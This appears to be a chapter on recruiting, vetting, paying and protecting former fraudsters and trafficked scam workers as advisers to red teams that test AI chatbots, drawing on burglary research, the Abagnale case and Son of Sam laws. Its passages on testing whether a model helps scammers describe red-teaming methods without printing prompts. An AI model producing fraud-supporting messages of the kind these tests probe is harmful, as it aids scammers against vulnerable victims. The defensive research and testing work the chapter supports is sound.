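Former offenders who earn a living from their stories are the easiest to find, because they advertise. Bernasco, introducing work by Shover and Hunter on the autobiographies of white-collar criminals, observes that such criminals have an obvious interest in looking good and plenty of time to create a plausible story. Shover and Hunter therefore read the autobiographies as apologies that reveal how the writers think, not as factual records of what they did. A professional speaker has the same interest in looking good, has years of practice in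 front of audiences, and could lose bookings by correcting an exaggeration.

### How burglary researchers screened people

Cromwell and colleagues accepted people only if they admitted to at least two burglaries a month and met two of three conditions: a court had convicted them of burglary or the police had labelled them as burglars, they considered themselves burglars, and their peers considered them burglars. The monthly minimum excluded occasional burglars and people who had stopped. Peer recognition is probably the hardest condition to fake, at least among people who work together, although the referral payments gave peers a reason to vouch for people too readily.

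Nee and colleagues needed experienced burglars for a simulated burglary on a computer. They didn't rely on convictions, because earlier studies had found that many experienced burglars have few. Instead, they looked for at least two of four signs of experience: a conviction for burglary, the person's own report, knowledge that came out unprompted during the simulation, and knowledge shown in an interview afterwards. All three researchers also had to agree on each person. They excluded six people who had committed only one or two burglaries, and four who had burgled only commercial premises.

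Of the 56 burglars who passed, 17 had no burglary conviction. Selecting people by conviction records alone would have excluded almost a third of the group. But the researchers could get records for only 20 of the 56, and those records confirmed the lack of a conviction for only two of the 17. The other 15 said they had none. When asked how many burglaries they had committed, 41 of the 56 gave no number and said only that they had done many, regularly, throughout their lives. The study that Jarrett describes set a firmer threshold of at least 20 burglaries in the previous three years, and half of its 50 burglars had committed more than 100.

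Three of Nee and colleagues' four signs came from what the person said, so a good talker who had never burgled a house could have passed. To reduce the temptation to pretend, the researchers told prisoners that they wanted people both with and without burglary experience, and asked about experience only after the simulation. A red team that advertises for former fraudsters and pays only them gives every applicant a reason to claim a criminal past.

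Judging people by their knowledge can also screen out skilled offenders. Nee and colleagues compared what their burglars said with what burglars had said in earlier studies. This is sensible when the earlier findings are as solid as they are for burglary, but a fraudster with a new method might sound ignorant to a panel that expects the old one. Testing knowledge in conversation also favours people who can explain their skill over those who have it but explain it poorly.

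Asking people what they did each day, for how long, and who gave them instructions works better for fraud than asking whether they consider themselves criminals. People who committed fraud may deny being criminals, as the telemarketers did, and a trafficked worker may rightly say that they were a victim.

### The Frank Abagnale case

Frank Abagnale is one of the world's best-known former fraudsters, but records contradict most of the story that made him famous. He claimed that as a teenager he had posed as a Pan Am pilot, a doctor in Georgia, a lawyer for the Louisiana attorney general's office and a professor at Brigham Young University. He said he had cashed more than $2 million in bad cheques across 26 countries while the FBI chased him. He told the story in lectures and on television in the 1970s, then in his memoir *Catch Me If You Can* (1980), which Steven Spielberg made into a film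 in 2002.

The science journalist Alan Logan checked Abagnale's story against public records for a book, *The Greatest Hoax on Earth* (2020). New York prison records place Abagnale in Great Meadow prison for most of the period from July 1965 to December 1968, when he was between 17 and 20. According to WHYY's *Could this famous conman be lying about his story?*, Logan found that Abagnale later dressed as a TWA pilot, but only for a few weeks. During those weeks he pursued a flight attendant, Paula Parks, who had told him she wasn't interested. Her parents in Baton Rouge took him in, and he stole about $1,200 in cheques from them and also stole from local businesses. In his own book, Abagnale claimed never to have robbed individuals.

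Abagnale later served short prison sentences in France and Sweden. After he returned to the United States, a federal court convicted him of forging ten Pan Am payroll cheques, worth less than $1,500 in total. So he was a cheque forger who sometimes wore a pilot's uniform, but the film's portrayal of him is inaccurate.

Reporters had found much of this out by 1978. Stephen Hall of the *San Francisco Chronicle* debunked a story about a theft at Boston's airport, and Ira Perry of *The Daily Oklahoman* checked Abagnale's claims line by line. A Pan Am spokesman told Perry that the company's security staff had never heard of the supposed $2.5 million in bad cheques, and would have remembered them. The Louisiana bar association reviewed its records and found that he had never taken its exam. WHYY reports that Abagnale said the journalists' sources were too embarrassed to admit he had conned them,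 but by that reasoning any denial would support his story.

Abagnale has since scaled back some of his claims. In 2002 he told *USA Today* that he had been a doctor and a lawyer for a few days each. In 2006 Scott Haws, a reporter for the Utah broadcaster KSL, asked about his claim to have taught sociology at Brigham Young by reading one chapter ahead of the students. Abagnale eventually conceded that he might have been a guest lecturer, but the university has no record of that either. When WHYY asked him about Logan's book, he replied that he had not read it and did not think it worthy of comment.

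Organisations kept booking Frank Abagnale as an authority on fraud. AARP (2015), the American association for older people, made him an ambassador for its Fraud Watch Network, and its announcement repeated the claims that he had posed as a pilot, an attorney and a doctor and cashed millions in fraudulent cheques. Georgia's attorney general then joined him in AARP's campaign to warn the public about scams. A business association in Louisiana, where a court had convicted him of theft and forgery in 1969, paid him a fee that Louisiana Voice (2021) estimates at $20,000. Google hosted a talk by him in 2017 and added a disclaimer to the video five years later. The software company SAS booked him as a keynote speaker in 2025 or later, well after Logan's book came out, and still described him as someone who had impersonated a pilot, a doctor and a lawyer "while cashing millions in fraudulent checks".

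His advice at the SAS event was ordinary and mostly sensible. He told the audience to be certain who is on the other end of a transaction, and said that prevention matters because victims rarely recover their money. Someone could know this without having impersonated a pilot, so useful advice is not evidence that his biography is true, though an audience may take it that way.

His stories are also convincingly detailed. In Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's publication, he says he got the idea of posing as a pilot when he was walking down 42nd Street in New York and saw an airline crew leave the old Commodore Hotel. Anyone vetting him who treated vivid detail as a sign of honesty would have been impressed.

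A prison record would have been more useful for checking Abagnale's story than any amount of listening to him. On an AARP podcast in 2019, he said that the fingerprints he left behind when he was "probably 18 or 19" had puzzled the FBI because it had no match on file. He was mostly in prison at those ages, and the FBI had already arrested him at 17. Anyone with his arrest history and a list of his claimed dates could have spotted the conflict in minutes. A call to the bar association, the university or Pan Am would have exposed other claims, as the reporters showed in 1978. Few people outside the reporters' own cities saw their articles at the time, but newspaper archives are now searchable, so interviewers no longer have that excuse for missing them.

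Asking where each confirmation came from would also have helped. The memoir, the film, AARP's announcement and SAS's introduction all depend on Abagnale, so none of them provides corroboration, which is support from a source that doesn't depend on the person who made the claim. *He Has Been Debunked Before*, an article based on Logan's book, blames journalists who reprinted old material without checking it.

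Abagnale would probably have passed the burglary researchers' screening if they had adapted it to fraud. He had convictions for forgery, he called himself a con man, he talked fluently about the work, and a panel of three might well have agreed on him. But those rules test whether someone has been an offender, not whether they did the particular things a team wants to hire them for. This matters to a red team because being an expert on forged paper cheques from 1970 doesn't make someone an expert on winning a victim's trust over several months.

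### A vetting checklist for a red team

The steps below are untested. They adapt the burglary researchers' rules to fraud and add the checks that would have caught Abagnale's inventions.

1. Write down the experience you need before you meet any candidates, for example "kept victims paying after the first payment". A wonderful story about something else doesn't qualify.
2. Recruit through at least two routes that have no connection with each other, such as a probation service and a charity that helps trafficked workers. Record who referred whom, and count people from the same crew as one source.
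3. Don't reveal which background you are hoping for. Invite people with several kinds of experience, so that nobody gains by inventing one.
4. Ask for tasks, dates and places, not labels. Find out which stages of the fraud the person carried out, which they watched and which they only heard about.
5. Set a minimum amount of experience. Burglary researchers have used two offences a month, or 20 in three years. For fraud, several months of regular work is a reasonable starting point.
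6. With the candidate's written permission, obtain court and custody records and compare them with the claimed dates. A missing conviction shouldn't count against anyone, but a prison term in the middle of the story should.
7. Find corroboration for the one or two claims that are your reason for choosing this person. A court file, an investigator, a former employer or a victim's published account will do. Books, films, speaker biographies and satisfied clients won't.
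8. Search for earlier challenges to the story, including in local newspapers, and ask the candidate about them. Be wary of an explanation that would work equally well against any evidence.
9. Ask whether the person earns money from telling the story. If so, rely on records for the facts, and spend the interview on details that aren't in the talk.
10. Have three people assess the candidate separately, at least one of whom has investigated this type of fraud. Accept the candidate only if all three agree.
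11. If someone seems credible but nothing can be corroborated, which may be common among trafficked workers, you can still interview them. Mark what they say as unconfirmed, and use it for ideas to test.
12. Record the date of the person's last involvement and the stages they saw, and keep this with everything they tell you, so that nobody later quotes a message-sender from 2019 on how scammers launder money today.

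## Paying, crediting and protecting former offenders

Criminologists and prison authorities disagree about whether to pay offenders for taking part in research. Their arguments mostly concern prisoners in academic or medical studies, so applying them to a former fraudster on a red team takes some guesswork. Four concerns are often treated as one: that payment pressures people into consenting, that it rewards crime, that withholding it exploits people, and that it changes what they say. They need separate answers, because a payment too small to pressure anyone could be unfair, and even a fair payment could encourage exaggeration.

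### Money and consent

Prison authorities usually don't let researchers pay prisoners, because they think prisoners aren't free enough to turn money down. Dodd, Sydes and colleagues (2026) argue in *Justice, Beneficence, and Respect* that Australian prisons should allow payment, but they also quote the Tasmanian prison service's reasoning that any advantage can affect a prisoner much more than it would someone outside.

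Prisoners themselves seem less worried about payment. Ravi, Christopher and colleagues (2018), in *Financial Payments for Participating in Research While Incarcerated*, surveyed 50 HIV-positive prisoners. Most thought prisoners should get some compensation for taking part in research, and most disagreed with statements that an offer of money would unduly influence them. Those who had spent longer in prison or had less education felt significantly more susceptible. All 50 had an interest in prisoners getting paid, and people are poor judges of what sways them, so the majority view isn't strong evidence that payment is harmless. The difference between groups is more useful because it suggests who may need extra time and advice before agreeing to take part.

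Australia's national guidance, which Dodd and colleagues rely on, is to consider whether a payment would lead someone to accept a risk they would otherwise refuse. That is a sensible test for a red team too, because most people work for money and their consent still counts. A former fraudster's main risks are incriminating themselves and angering old associates. Someone on parole with the rent due might describe an uncharged crime to keep a well-paid session going. Dodd and colleagues recommend paying people for a partial contribution, so that they can withdraw without a financial penalty. A red team could go further and pay for the whole session even if someone ends it early.

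Pressure to take part can come from the person who makes the invitation as well as from the amount paid. *Ethics of health research with prisoners in Canada* quotes Canada's research ethics policy, which defines undue influence as the effect of "an unequal power relationship" on whether consent is voluntary. By that definition, even an unpaid invitation is a problem if it comes from a probation officer who will later report on the person's attitude. A red team that recruits through a probation service should ask officers only to hand out its contact details, and shouldn't tell them who replied.

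### Rewarding crime

In a 2012 article that Dodd and colleagues cite to support their own case, Hanson and colleagues reviewed the objections to paying offenders and found no ethical principle that would justify a blanket refusal. They accepted that a large payment could undermine punishment and deterrence, so they proposed that offenders get no more than people typically get for other socially valued activities, such as prison work or a minimum-wage job.

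Dodd and colleagues reject prison wages as a benchmark because they are so far below wages outside. They would pay prisoners what anyone else would get for similar research, up to the 100 Australian dollars that New South Wales allows. The gap between the minimum wage and what others are paid for the same work may be small for a single interview, but it is large for a month of testing a chatbot, where the other testers may be security consultants.

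Paying a former fraudster the same hourly rate as other outside experts is probably the easiest policy to defend, but a victim could still object that the adviser earns the money only because of the fraud. The company can partly answer this by paying for hours worked and never paying more to someone who stole more. It can't answer the objection completely, because it is buying experience of crime.

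### Working for nothing

Dodd and colleagues cite a global review by Mambro and colleagues in which 65% of prison studies offered participants no payment. When researchers did pay, they most often made a single cash payment, ranging from US$3 to US$610. Dodd and colleagues call it discriminatory and exploitative to deny prisoners what other participants receive, particularly when researchers ask them to revisit traumatic events.

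Dodd and colleagues answer the worry about consent by saying the sums are too small to leave prisoners better or worse off. But they also say that refusing to pay is unjust because it reinforces prisoners' economic exclusion. It is hard for a $100 payment to be both too small to affect prisoners' finances and large enough that withholding it adds to their exclusion. Their simpler argument, that people should get paid for their time, doesn't depend on either claim. It is also stronger for an AI company than for a university, because the company expects to sell the product that the interviews improve.

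Whether a team may pay someone depends heavily on where that person is. In Australia, only New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory support paying prisoners for research. Victoria refuses it even for people on parole, which could affect a former offender living at home. Western Australia bans "incentives", but an official told Dodd and colleagues that it was acceptable to pay participants for their time if the payment wasn't used as an incentive. In the United States, a 2009 survey found that 21 of 48 prison systems allowed payment.

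In Canada, Matheson and colleagues found in 2012 that 92% of provincial and territorial corrections departments had no written guidelines on incentives for prisoners who take part in research, while 46% allowed incentives case by case. Without a written rule, a sympathetic official can still approve payment, but researchers can't plan on it and prisoners have no rule to appeal to. Carceral Geography's *Prisoners in Medical Research* summarises a practical objection to paying that Matheson and colleagues also raised, which is that prisoners who don't qualify for a study may resent those who do. That resentment could also lead to participants being exposed as having talked to outsiders about fraud.

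### Three ways to pay

Dodd and colleagues expect people who are paid properly to engage more and provide richer, more accurate data. They base this on research on surveys, where the main problem is getting people to answer carefully. But a former fraudster may answer carefully and still say whatever earns the most, so how a team pays probably affects accuracy more than whether it pays.

Hourly pay gives the adviser no reason to exaggerate any particular finding, but it rewards working slowly and being interesting enough to get invited back. A team can reduce both problems by agreeing on the number of sessions in advance.

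Paying for each referral gives people a reason to vouch for others too readily, as it did for the burglars in Cromwell and colleagues' study. If the fee depends on acceptance, the referrer also has a reason to coach the newcomer on what the panel wants to hear. A small flat fee for each introduction, with a limit of two per person, would weaken that motive, though it would bring in some unsuitable candidates.

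Payment per discovered failure is common in computer security, where companies offer "bug bounties" to outsiders who find flaws in their software. This works reasonably well because the company can usually reproduce the flaw. A red team that hires a former fraudster to judge whether a chatbot's message would have fooled a lonely widower can't check the answer that way. If the team paid per failure, the former fraudster would earn more for saying yes than for saying no.

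Suppose an adviser spends 40 hours producing 50 conversations with a model. The adviser believes that 6 would help a scammer, 14 are doubtful and 30 are useless. The company pays $200 for each failure that its reviewer accepts. The reviewer accepts all 6 strong cases, but has little evidence for judging the doubtful ones and accepts half of any that are submitted.

| | Adviser reports only the 6 strong cases | Adviser also presents the 14 doubtful cases as failures |
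|---|---|---|
| Pay at $200 per accepted failure | $1,200 | $2,600 |
| Pay at $60 an hour | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Failure rate the company records | 12% | 26% |

Under the bounty, exaggeration more than doubles both the adviser's pay and the failure rate that the company records, while under hourly pay it doesn't raise the adviser's pay. The adviser can exaggerate without lying, by counting every doubtful case as a failure.

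It is better to pay advisers by the hour and ask them to sort findings into strong, doubtful and useless than to charge them $200 for each rejected report. With that charge, an adviser who submitted doubtful cases would break even on average, because half would earn $200 and half would lose it. Advisers could no longer expect to profit from doubtful cases, but an honest adviser would have no reason to mention them either, and they may include a new method that the reviewer doesn't recognise.

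### Laws on profiting from crime

Americans call laws that stop criminals profiting from stories about their crimes "Son of Sam" laws, after the nickname of the serial killer David Berkowitz. New York passed the first in 1977. It covered anyone who contracted to pay an accused or convicted person for a book, film or similar account of the crime, or for their thoughts and feelings about it. The payer had to send the money to a state board, which held it for five years for victims to claim.

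In 1991 the Supreme Court struck down the law 8–0, with one justice not taking part, according to the Department of Justice's *The First Amendment Problems of "Son Of Sam" Laws*. The Congressional Research Service's *The "Son of Sam" Case* (2002) sets out the reasoning. The Court agreed that the state had a compelling interest in compensating victims from the proceeds of crime, but saw little reason to take the money only from what criminals earned by speaking or writing. The law also covered too many books, potentially including Saint Augustine's *Confessions*, in which he admits stealing pears, because it applied to any work that mentioned the writer's crime, however briefly, even if no court had convicted the writer.

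New York's current law, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Section 632-A Crime victims*, is no longer limited to stories. It defines "profits from a crime" to include assets obtained by using "unique knowledge" gained while committing or preparing the crime. A red team's fee to a former offender for explaining how to keep a fraud victim paying looks close to that description. A company could argue that the knowledge isn't unique because thousands of fraudsters have it, but it would be unwise to rely on this without legal advice.

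The law's exemption for "earned income", meaning income from a person's own labour, and its $10,000 reporting threshold apply only to a category called "funds of a convicted person". Neither applies if a consulting fee counts as profits from a crime, so even a $500 fee could require reporting. The crime must be a felony that the person has been charged with or convicted of. It can have happened outside New York if the victim lived in the state.

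The law doesn't forbid the payment, but the company has to notify the state's victim services office, which tells the known victims. Victims have three years to sue after they discover the money, and the office can ask a court to freeze it in the meantime. A company that knowingly and wilfully fails to give notice may have to pay an amount equal to the fee, plus a penalty of up to $1,000 or 10% of the fee, whichever is greater. Victims of old crimes may also be able to sue. In a decision published by FindLaw, a New York court considered a claim over crimes committed in 1986 and held that the victim's extra time to sue did not depend on the $10,000 threshold.

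New York has already used the law against a fraudster's fee for television consulting. Anna Sorokin posed as a German heiress and conned people, banks and businesses out of $275,000. Gothamist's *'SoHo Grifter' Anna Sorokin Might Not See That Netflix Money After All* (2019) reports that her contract for a Netflix series included $15,000 per episode for consulting. The attorney general's office tried to block that fee and the other payments, according to the Daily Dot, and the Associated Press reports that prosecutors wanted the money she was owed to go to the banks and hotels she had defrauded. They let her keep $30,000 that had already gone to her lawyer. The case shows that the state will pursue a consulting fee, but it doesn't establish that the state would pursue one for testing a chatbot, which is less like selling the story of one's crimes than advising on a drama about them is.

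Federal law is less of a concern for fraud. According to the Congressional Research Service, the federal version covers only espionage and federal crimes that physically harm someone, and is probably unconstitutional. Other states have their own laws, so a company needs to check the laws where the adviser lives, where the crime took place and where the victims were. It should also ask whether the adviser still owes victims money under a court order. Paying some of the fee towards that debt would answer the victims better than arguing over the meaning of "unique".

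### A former fraudster as co-author

Sutherland hid his professional thief's identity with the pseudonym Chic Conwell. Harding and colleagues instead named a former fraudster, Tony Sales, as a co-author of their fraud theory in the *British Journal of Criminology*. The other authors are three academics and Andy McDonald of We Fight Fraud, a company Sales co-founded, according to The Payments Association's *Redefining fraud prevention*.

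Their argument for doing so is based on "epistemic authority", which means having other people recognise what you say as knowledge. Police officers and academics get it from their job titles, but former fraudsters rarely have it, even though Harding and colleagues consider them the most knowledgeable about how fraud works. Theory produced only by officials and academics will tend to repeat what they already believe. So the group spent three years developing the theory together, mostly in workshops where they applied it to past fraud-prevention work and criticised one another's views.

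According to the theory, fraudsters need "liminal" spaces, in-between settings where the usual rules are unclear and a stranger can pose as the person who knows what to do. On a dating app, for example, two people are no longer strangers but not yet a couple, so a request that would seem odd between strangers or within a couple can go unquestioned. Harding and colleagues conclude that academics who have never committed fraud can only guess at how a fraudster thinks. They also say that testing a business "through the eyes of a criminal", including by red teaming, requires people with lived experience.

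Sales's experience is good evidence of how a fraudster uses a dating app, but much weaker evidence that no fraud can succeed without a liminal space, because one career covers only some kinds of fraud. The authors write as "we", so a reader often can't tell whether a point comes from Sales, the police or the academic literature. They also don't compare tests that used people with lived experience with tests that didn't, so their recommendation for red teaming is based on argument rather than test results.

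Victims have a stronger complaint about giving former fraudsters a byline. Harding and colleagues say that theory should include people with lived experience of "all aspects" of fraud where possible, but they don't describe any of themselves as a victim. A fraudster knows what he said on the telephone, but the victim knows why it was convincing, what she nearly asked, and what happened to her afterwards. Giving only the fraudster a byline corrects one imbalance but leaves another. A victim who finds the name of the person who robbed her on a prestigious article may also see it as a reward. A team can still include former fraudsters, but it has good reason to have victims review the same material and to give them the same credit.

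The article recommends testing by people with lived experience, and it gives We Fight Fraud as the affiliation of Sales and McDonald. The company sells fraud-prevention training and testing, as The Payments Association describes. The article lists Harding only under Lancaster University, although the programme for IGPP's *Combatting Public Sector Fraud 2023* (2023) also named her as We Fight Fraud's Director of Research and Education, and FF News' *Understanding the Criminals Behind the Fraud* calls her its chief executive at a 2024 event. This commercial interest doesn't make their argument wrong, since people who believe in a method often go on to sell it, but readers of a paper or a red-team report should know who stands to gain from its advice.

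If a red team credits an adviser by name, outsiders can check the adviser's history, but online searches will connect the adviser with fraud for the rest of their life. A credit is also an endorsement, and someone like Frank Abagnale would have put it in his speaker biography. A credit that states the task, such as "reviewed 40 simulated romance scams", is harder to inflate than "fraud expert".

### What a team can promise to keep secret

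No company can guarantee a former offender complete confidentiality, because a court can order it to hand over its records. A Boston College oral history project promised former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland secrecy until they died. In 2011 American prosecutors subpoenaed some of the recordings at the request of the British authorities, and the courts made the college hand over part of the material. In the United States, federal certificates of confidentiality protect some research records from such demands, but a company's tests of its own product may not qualify.

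The safest approach to unprosecuted crimes is not to record them. Many legal systems don't generally require people to report past crimes, but exceptions are common, for example for child protection, terrorism and money laundering. The team should tell advisers about the exceptions before asking any questions. It should also ask them to leave out victims' names and exact dates, places and amounts for anything that hasn't gone to court. The team can learn what it needs, such as how an adviser reassured a hesitant victim, without these details.

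This conflicts with good vetting, which depends on dates and places. The team could check the person's history using crimes that have already been through the courts, and keep discussion of other crimes general. It then couldn't corroborate what the person says about those other crimes. If the person has no convictions, the team may not be able to corroborate much at all.

People whom traffickers forced to run scams need more protection than people who chose to offend. The same person may be a victim, a witness and, to some police forces, a suspect. If they are seeking asylum or giving evidence against their traffickers, each extra recorded account could contain a small inconsistency that a lawyer can use against them. They should speak to their own lawyer before the interview, and a support charity should be able to stop it. The team shouldn't ask them to write scam messages again, since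 their comments on a model's messages would usually provide the same information. Traffickers may still be able to reach some interviewees' relatives or pursue them for debts, and an unusual detail about a compound could identify an interviewee even without a name.

Staff need protection too, less from violence than from manipulation, the skill the company hired the adviser for. The adviser may be entirely reformed, and most of the precautions are sensible with any outside contractor. Staff should use company accounts instead of personal phone numbers, work in pairs and write down any request for a favour. Whoever approves the adviser's pay shouldn't also be their daily contact. Limiting and logging the adviser's access to systems protects the adviser as well, because people will suspect the former fraudster first if customer data leaks.

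A team deciding what to publish has to weigh what defenders would learn against what a beginner would gain. Harding and colleagues explain how a fraudster can set a dating app's location to a financial district to find people who work in banks. Publishing this seems reasonable, because a bank can warn its staff about it and an experienced fraudster would already know it. Publishing a tested script that gets a particular model to keep a victim paying seems harder to justify, at least until the developer has fixed the problem. A team can usually publish the stage of the fraud, the number of attempts, the failure rate and the type of fix, while withholding the working prompts, the names of data suppliers and any details that identify an adviser.

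Researchers who studied scam compounds chose not to release their code or interview transcripts, and a red team may well do the same. Withholding this material makes the work harder to check. The red team can partly address this by letting an outside reviewer read the transcripts under a confidentiality agreement and report whether they support the published findings.

### Model terms of engagement

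A lawyer would need to adapt these terms to the country and the person. "The adviser" is the former offender or trafficked worker.

1. **Pay.** The company pays the adviser the hourly rate it pays other outside experts, for an agreed number of sessions. The rate doesn't depend on the adviser's past crimes or on what the adviser finds.
2. **Stopping.** The adviser may skip any question or end any session without giving a reason, and still receives the full fee for that session.
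3. **Referrals.** The company pays a flat $50 for each introduction, for no more than two people, whether or not it hires them. The person referred makes the first contact.
4. **Legal advice.** Before signing, the adviser gets two hours with a lawyer of their own choice, at the company's expense.
5. **Victims' claims.** Before the first payment, the company checks laws on profits from crime, any parole conditions and any money the adviser owes to victims. It tells the adviser in writing what it must report and how much of the fee victims could claim.
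6. **Uncharged crimes.** The adviser describes methods but gives no victims' names, exact dates, places or amounts for any crime that hasn't gone to court. If the adviser starts to do so, the interviewer interrupts.
7. **Confidentiality.** The company stores the adviser's name separately from the notes. It will disclose records if a court orders it to, and will warn the adviser first where the law allows. It will also report a child at risk, a threat of serious harm or a fraud still in progress.
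8. **Trafficked workers.** The adviser may bring a support worker, who can stop the session. The company won't ask the adviser to write scam messages or act out a scam.
9. **Access and conduct.** The adviser works only on logged company accounts, without customer data, and keeps no copies. Two members of staff attend each session. Neither side asks the other for loans, favours or private contact.
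10. **Credit.** The adviser chooses between their own name, a pseudonym and no credit. Any credit states the tasks they performed. Victims who review the work get the same choice.
11. **Publication.** The adviser sees any passage based on their account before publication and may remove details that could identify them. They may not change the findings. The company withholds working prompts and scripts until it has fixed the failures they expose.
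12. **Interests.** The adviser and the staff who write the report declare any business that could profit from its recommendations, including paid talks, books and consultancy, and the company prints the declarations with the report.

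## Judging how far an account can be trusted

A red team that chooses an adviser carefully and pays by the hour can still hear things that aren't true. Suppose a former romance scammer says, "I always studied a victim for a week before I wrote to her." A team that believes him will test whether a model helps with a week of research on one person, but may not test whether it helps someone send the same greeting to 500 people. His claim could be wrong in several ways, and each needs a different check.

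### How accounts go wrong

The scammer may be lying because he wants the job, or because he is protecting a partner who did the research. He may have forgotten how soon he stopped bothering with research. He may also be flattering himself by describing his most careful fraud as if it were typical.

If he adds that the research helped him avoid people who couldn't afford the loss, he is also making an excuse. In 1957 the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza called this "neutralization", a justification that lets people break a rule they otherwise accept. They described five kinds: denying responsibility, denying that anyone got hurt, denying that the victim deserves sympathy, attacking one's critics, and citing loyalty to friends or family. Like Cressey, they thought such justifications came before the crime and made it possible.

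Retrospective rationalism means retelling a past crime as more planned and reasoned than it was. The scammer who describes a week of research may have pursued whoever replied first, then added the research to his story because a competent scammer would have done it. He may believe his own account. This often overlaps with self-flattery, but it can also make the person look worse, since most people blame a planned fraud more than an impulsive one.

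The criminologist Henk Elffers, whose work Bernasco introduces, sorts the threats to an interview into misinformation, misunderstanding and misleading. Misunderstanding can be the interviewer's fault. The scammer might say "studied" and mean ten minutes looking at photographs. Elffers recommends a strict list of permitted questions, because interviewers suggest answers or skip questions they think they can already answer. Bernasco points out that this conflicts with the usual practice of keeping interviews informal so that people speak openly. A red team could let each adviser talk freely first and then ask all of them the same fixed questions, such as "What did you know about the last person you wrote to before you sent the first message?"

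The anthropologist Frank van Gemert, in the same volume, reports that people sometimes fool researchers at first, but that repeated observation usually exposes their lies. Repeated interviews are less helpful for catching honest mistakes.

### Returning to the scene in Texas

Most of the evidence for retrospective rationalism in burglary comes from the Texas study by Cromwell and colleagues. They interviewed 30 active burglars, 27 men and three women, aged 16 to 43. Each burglar's first interview lasted three to four hours and covered how they started, checked a house, and sold what they took. Most could describe a textbook burglary, and they often described their own past crimes as if they had committed them that way.

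The researchers then used a method they called staged activity analysis, in which offenders revisit the sites of past crimes with a researcher and re-enact their decisions without committing an offence. Each burglar took part in up to eight sessions. They led the researcher to a house they had burgled, using the same route and means of travel as on the day of the burglary. There they explained what they had noticed, how they had checked that nobody was home, how they got in and what they took.

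The burglars also chose a nearby house they would have avoided, and rated houses that other burglars had hit or rejected. A score of 0 meant they wouldn't burgle the house under present conditions, and 10 meant they would take steps to do it right then. Some sessions took place at night, some with the burglar's usual partners, and some while the burglar was high or in withdrawal. The sessions totaled 310 hours.

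At the houses, the burglars' accounts seldom matched the careful planning they had described earlier. Some had happened to pass a house when the residents were clearly out and a window or garage door was open. Others knew the house from an innocent visit as a guest, delivery driver or maintenance worker. Still others had driven around until they saw a chance. By the researchers' count, over 75% of the burglaries they reconstructed exploited an opportunity. Even burglars they classed as professionals took opportunities when they arose.

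Cromwell and colleagues think the burglars remembered their crimes in a way that suited their self-image. Burglars admire professionalism and inventiveness, and few would at first admit to being opportunists. The researchers think a police officer asked how to conduct an interrogation will likewise probably describe official procedure and leave out the habits learned on the job.

The sessions also exposed ordinary lying. The researchers eventually found that all 30 burglars used drugs regularly, but only about half admitted it in the first interview. The other admissions came after the third or fourth interview, sometimes only when a researcher pointed out inconsistencies. Pressing people could also produce false admissions. But the researchers cite urine tests of male arrestees in 21 American cities, which in most of the cities revealed two to four times as many drug users as the arrestees'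 own statements did.

The evidence for retrospective rationalism is weaker than the evidence for lying about drugs, because urine tests can check claims about drug use but no comparable test can show whether someone planned a burglary. Interviewing a burglar outside a house limits what he can invent, since he can't easily claim to have watched a back door from a place with no view of it, but it doesn't show what he was thinking.

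Some of the mismatch may also come from the questions. In the first interview, burglars described a desirable target and how they would carry out a hypothetical burglary, as well as what they had done. People asked how to do a job tend to describe doing it properly. The researchers describe "considerable disparity" between the interviews and the reconstructions, but that phrase doesn't show how many of the 30 changed their accounts.

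The abstract of *How Residential Burglars Choose Targets* (Cromwell, Olson and Avary, 1991), a journal article on the same study, attributes this kind of reconstruction to burglars interviewed in prison or recalling old crimes. But the burglars in the study were active, and none were interviewed in prison. They still tidied up their stories, so a red team should expect the same from any former offender.

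### Why one study found 7% and another over 75%

In an earlier study, Bennett and Wright had classed only 7% of 117 burglars as opportunists, a much smaller share than in the Texas study. Most of the gap, and perhaps all of it, comes from how the two studies defined and counted opportunism, so it is weak evidence that Bennett and Wright's burglars had made up their accounts of careful planning.

Bennett and Wright divided burglars into planners, who chose a target well in advance; searchers, who went looking for one; and opportunists, who responded "there and then" to a house that looked inviting. Cromwell and colleagues counted searchers as opportunists too, regardless of how much time passed between choosing a house and burgling it.

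Cromwell and colleagues' broader definition of opportunism includes crimes that many people would call planned. Ramon, a burglar, told them he was driving around looking for a target when he saw a house that looked perfect but was too big to do alone. He recruited three other men, went back about a week later and burgled it. They call his decision opportunistic, although they say he then acted as a planner would. Another time, he passed a vulnerable house on his way home from a party and burgled it at once, which is opportunism by either definition.

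The studies also counted different things, since the 7% is a share of burglars and the 75% is a share of burglaries. Ramon could count once as a searcher in Bennett and Wright's figures and add several opportunistic burglaries to the Texas figures.

Cromwell and colleagues say that nobody in their own sample fitted Bennett and Wright's definition of an opportunist, so the two studies can be compared on the same definition. The Texas figure is 0 out of 30, compared with 7% in Bennett and Wright's study. Even if 7% of all burglars were opportunists, a random sample of 30 would include only about two, and about 11% of such samples would include none. Neither group was a random sample, but the figures give no reason to think that the two studies found different kinds of burglar.

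The contradiction between the percentages is therefore poor evidence of retrospective rationalism. Better evidence is that the same people described their crimes differently in an office than at the house.

A red team that compares interviews may find that people describe similar preparation differently. One former scammer may say he "planned everything" because he kept a list of opening messages, while another who used a similar list says he "just improvised". Before deciding that the two disagree, the team needs to ask each of them what he had prepared and when.

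### Six hundred houses

Cromwell and colleagues also looked for support that didn't depend on the burglars' word. They took 300 houses from police records of burglaries in 1987 and 1988, and 300 from the tax rolls with no reported burglary in those years. For each house, they recorded the distance to places such as the nearest corner, stop sign, school and church, the traffic outside, and whether there was a garage.

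A statistical rule based on features of the houses and their locations correctly classified 90.5% of the burgled houses and 80% of those that had not been burgled. Burgled houses tended to be closer to schools, churches, corners, stop signs and traffic lights, and to be on streets with slower traffic. About 39% of them were on a corner, compared with roughly 25% of all the houses studied. Houses without a garage were also more likely to have been burgled. The burglars explained that a missing car was a good sign that nobody was home.

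The researchers suggest that burglars notice houses during everyday trips, such as while waiting at a stop sign. One burglar, Jesse, recalled that as a boy he picked out a house on his way to the skating rink and burgled it on the way home. The house comparison fits that account well, but it also fits a careful planner who prefers houses he passes often because he can watch them. It therefore corroborates what the burglars said about where they found targets, but can't show how much they planned.

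In another check, the researchers asked students to rate some of the same houses. The students could tell burgled houses from those that burglars had rejected about as well as the burglars could, although they tended to rate all the houses as more vulnerable. When everyone had to assume that nobody was home, the students no longer consistently told the two kinds of house apart. A red team could likewise ask people with no criminal past the questions it asks its adviser. If their answers match the adviser's, the answers may be right, but they aren't evidence that the adviser has special knowledge.

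### Checking answers against official records

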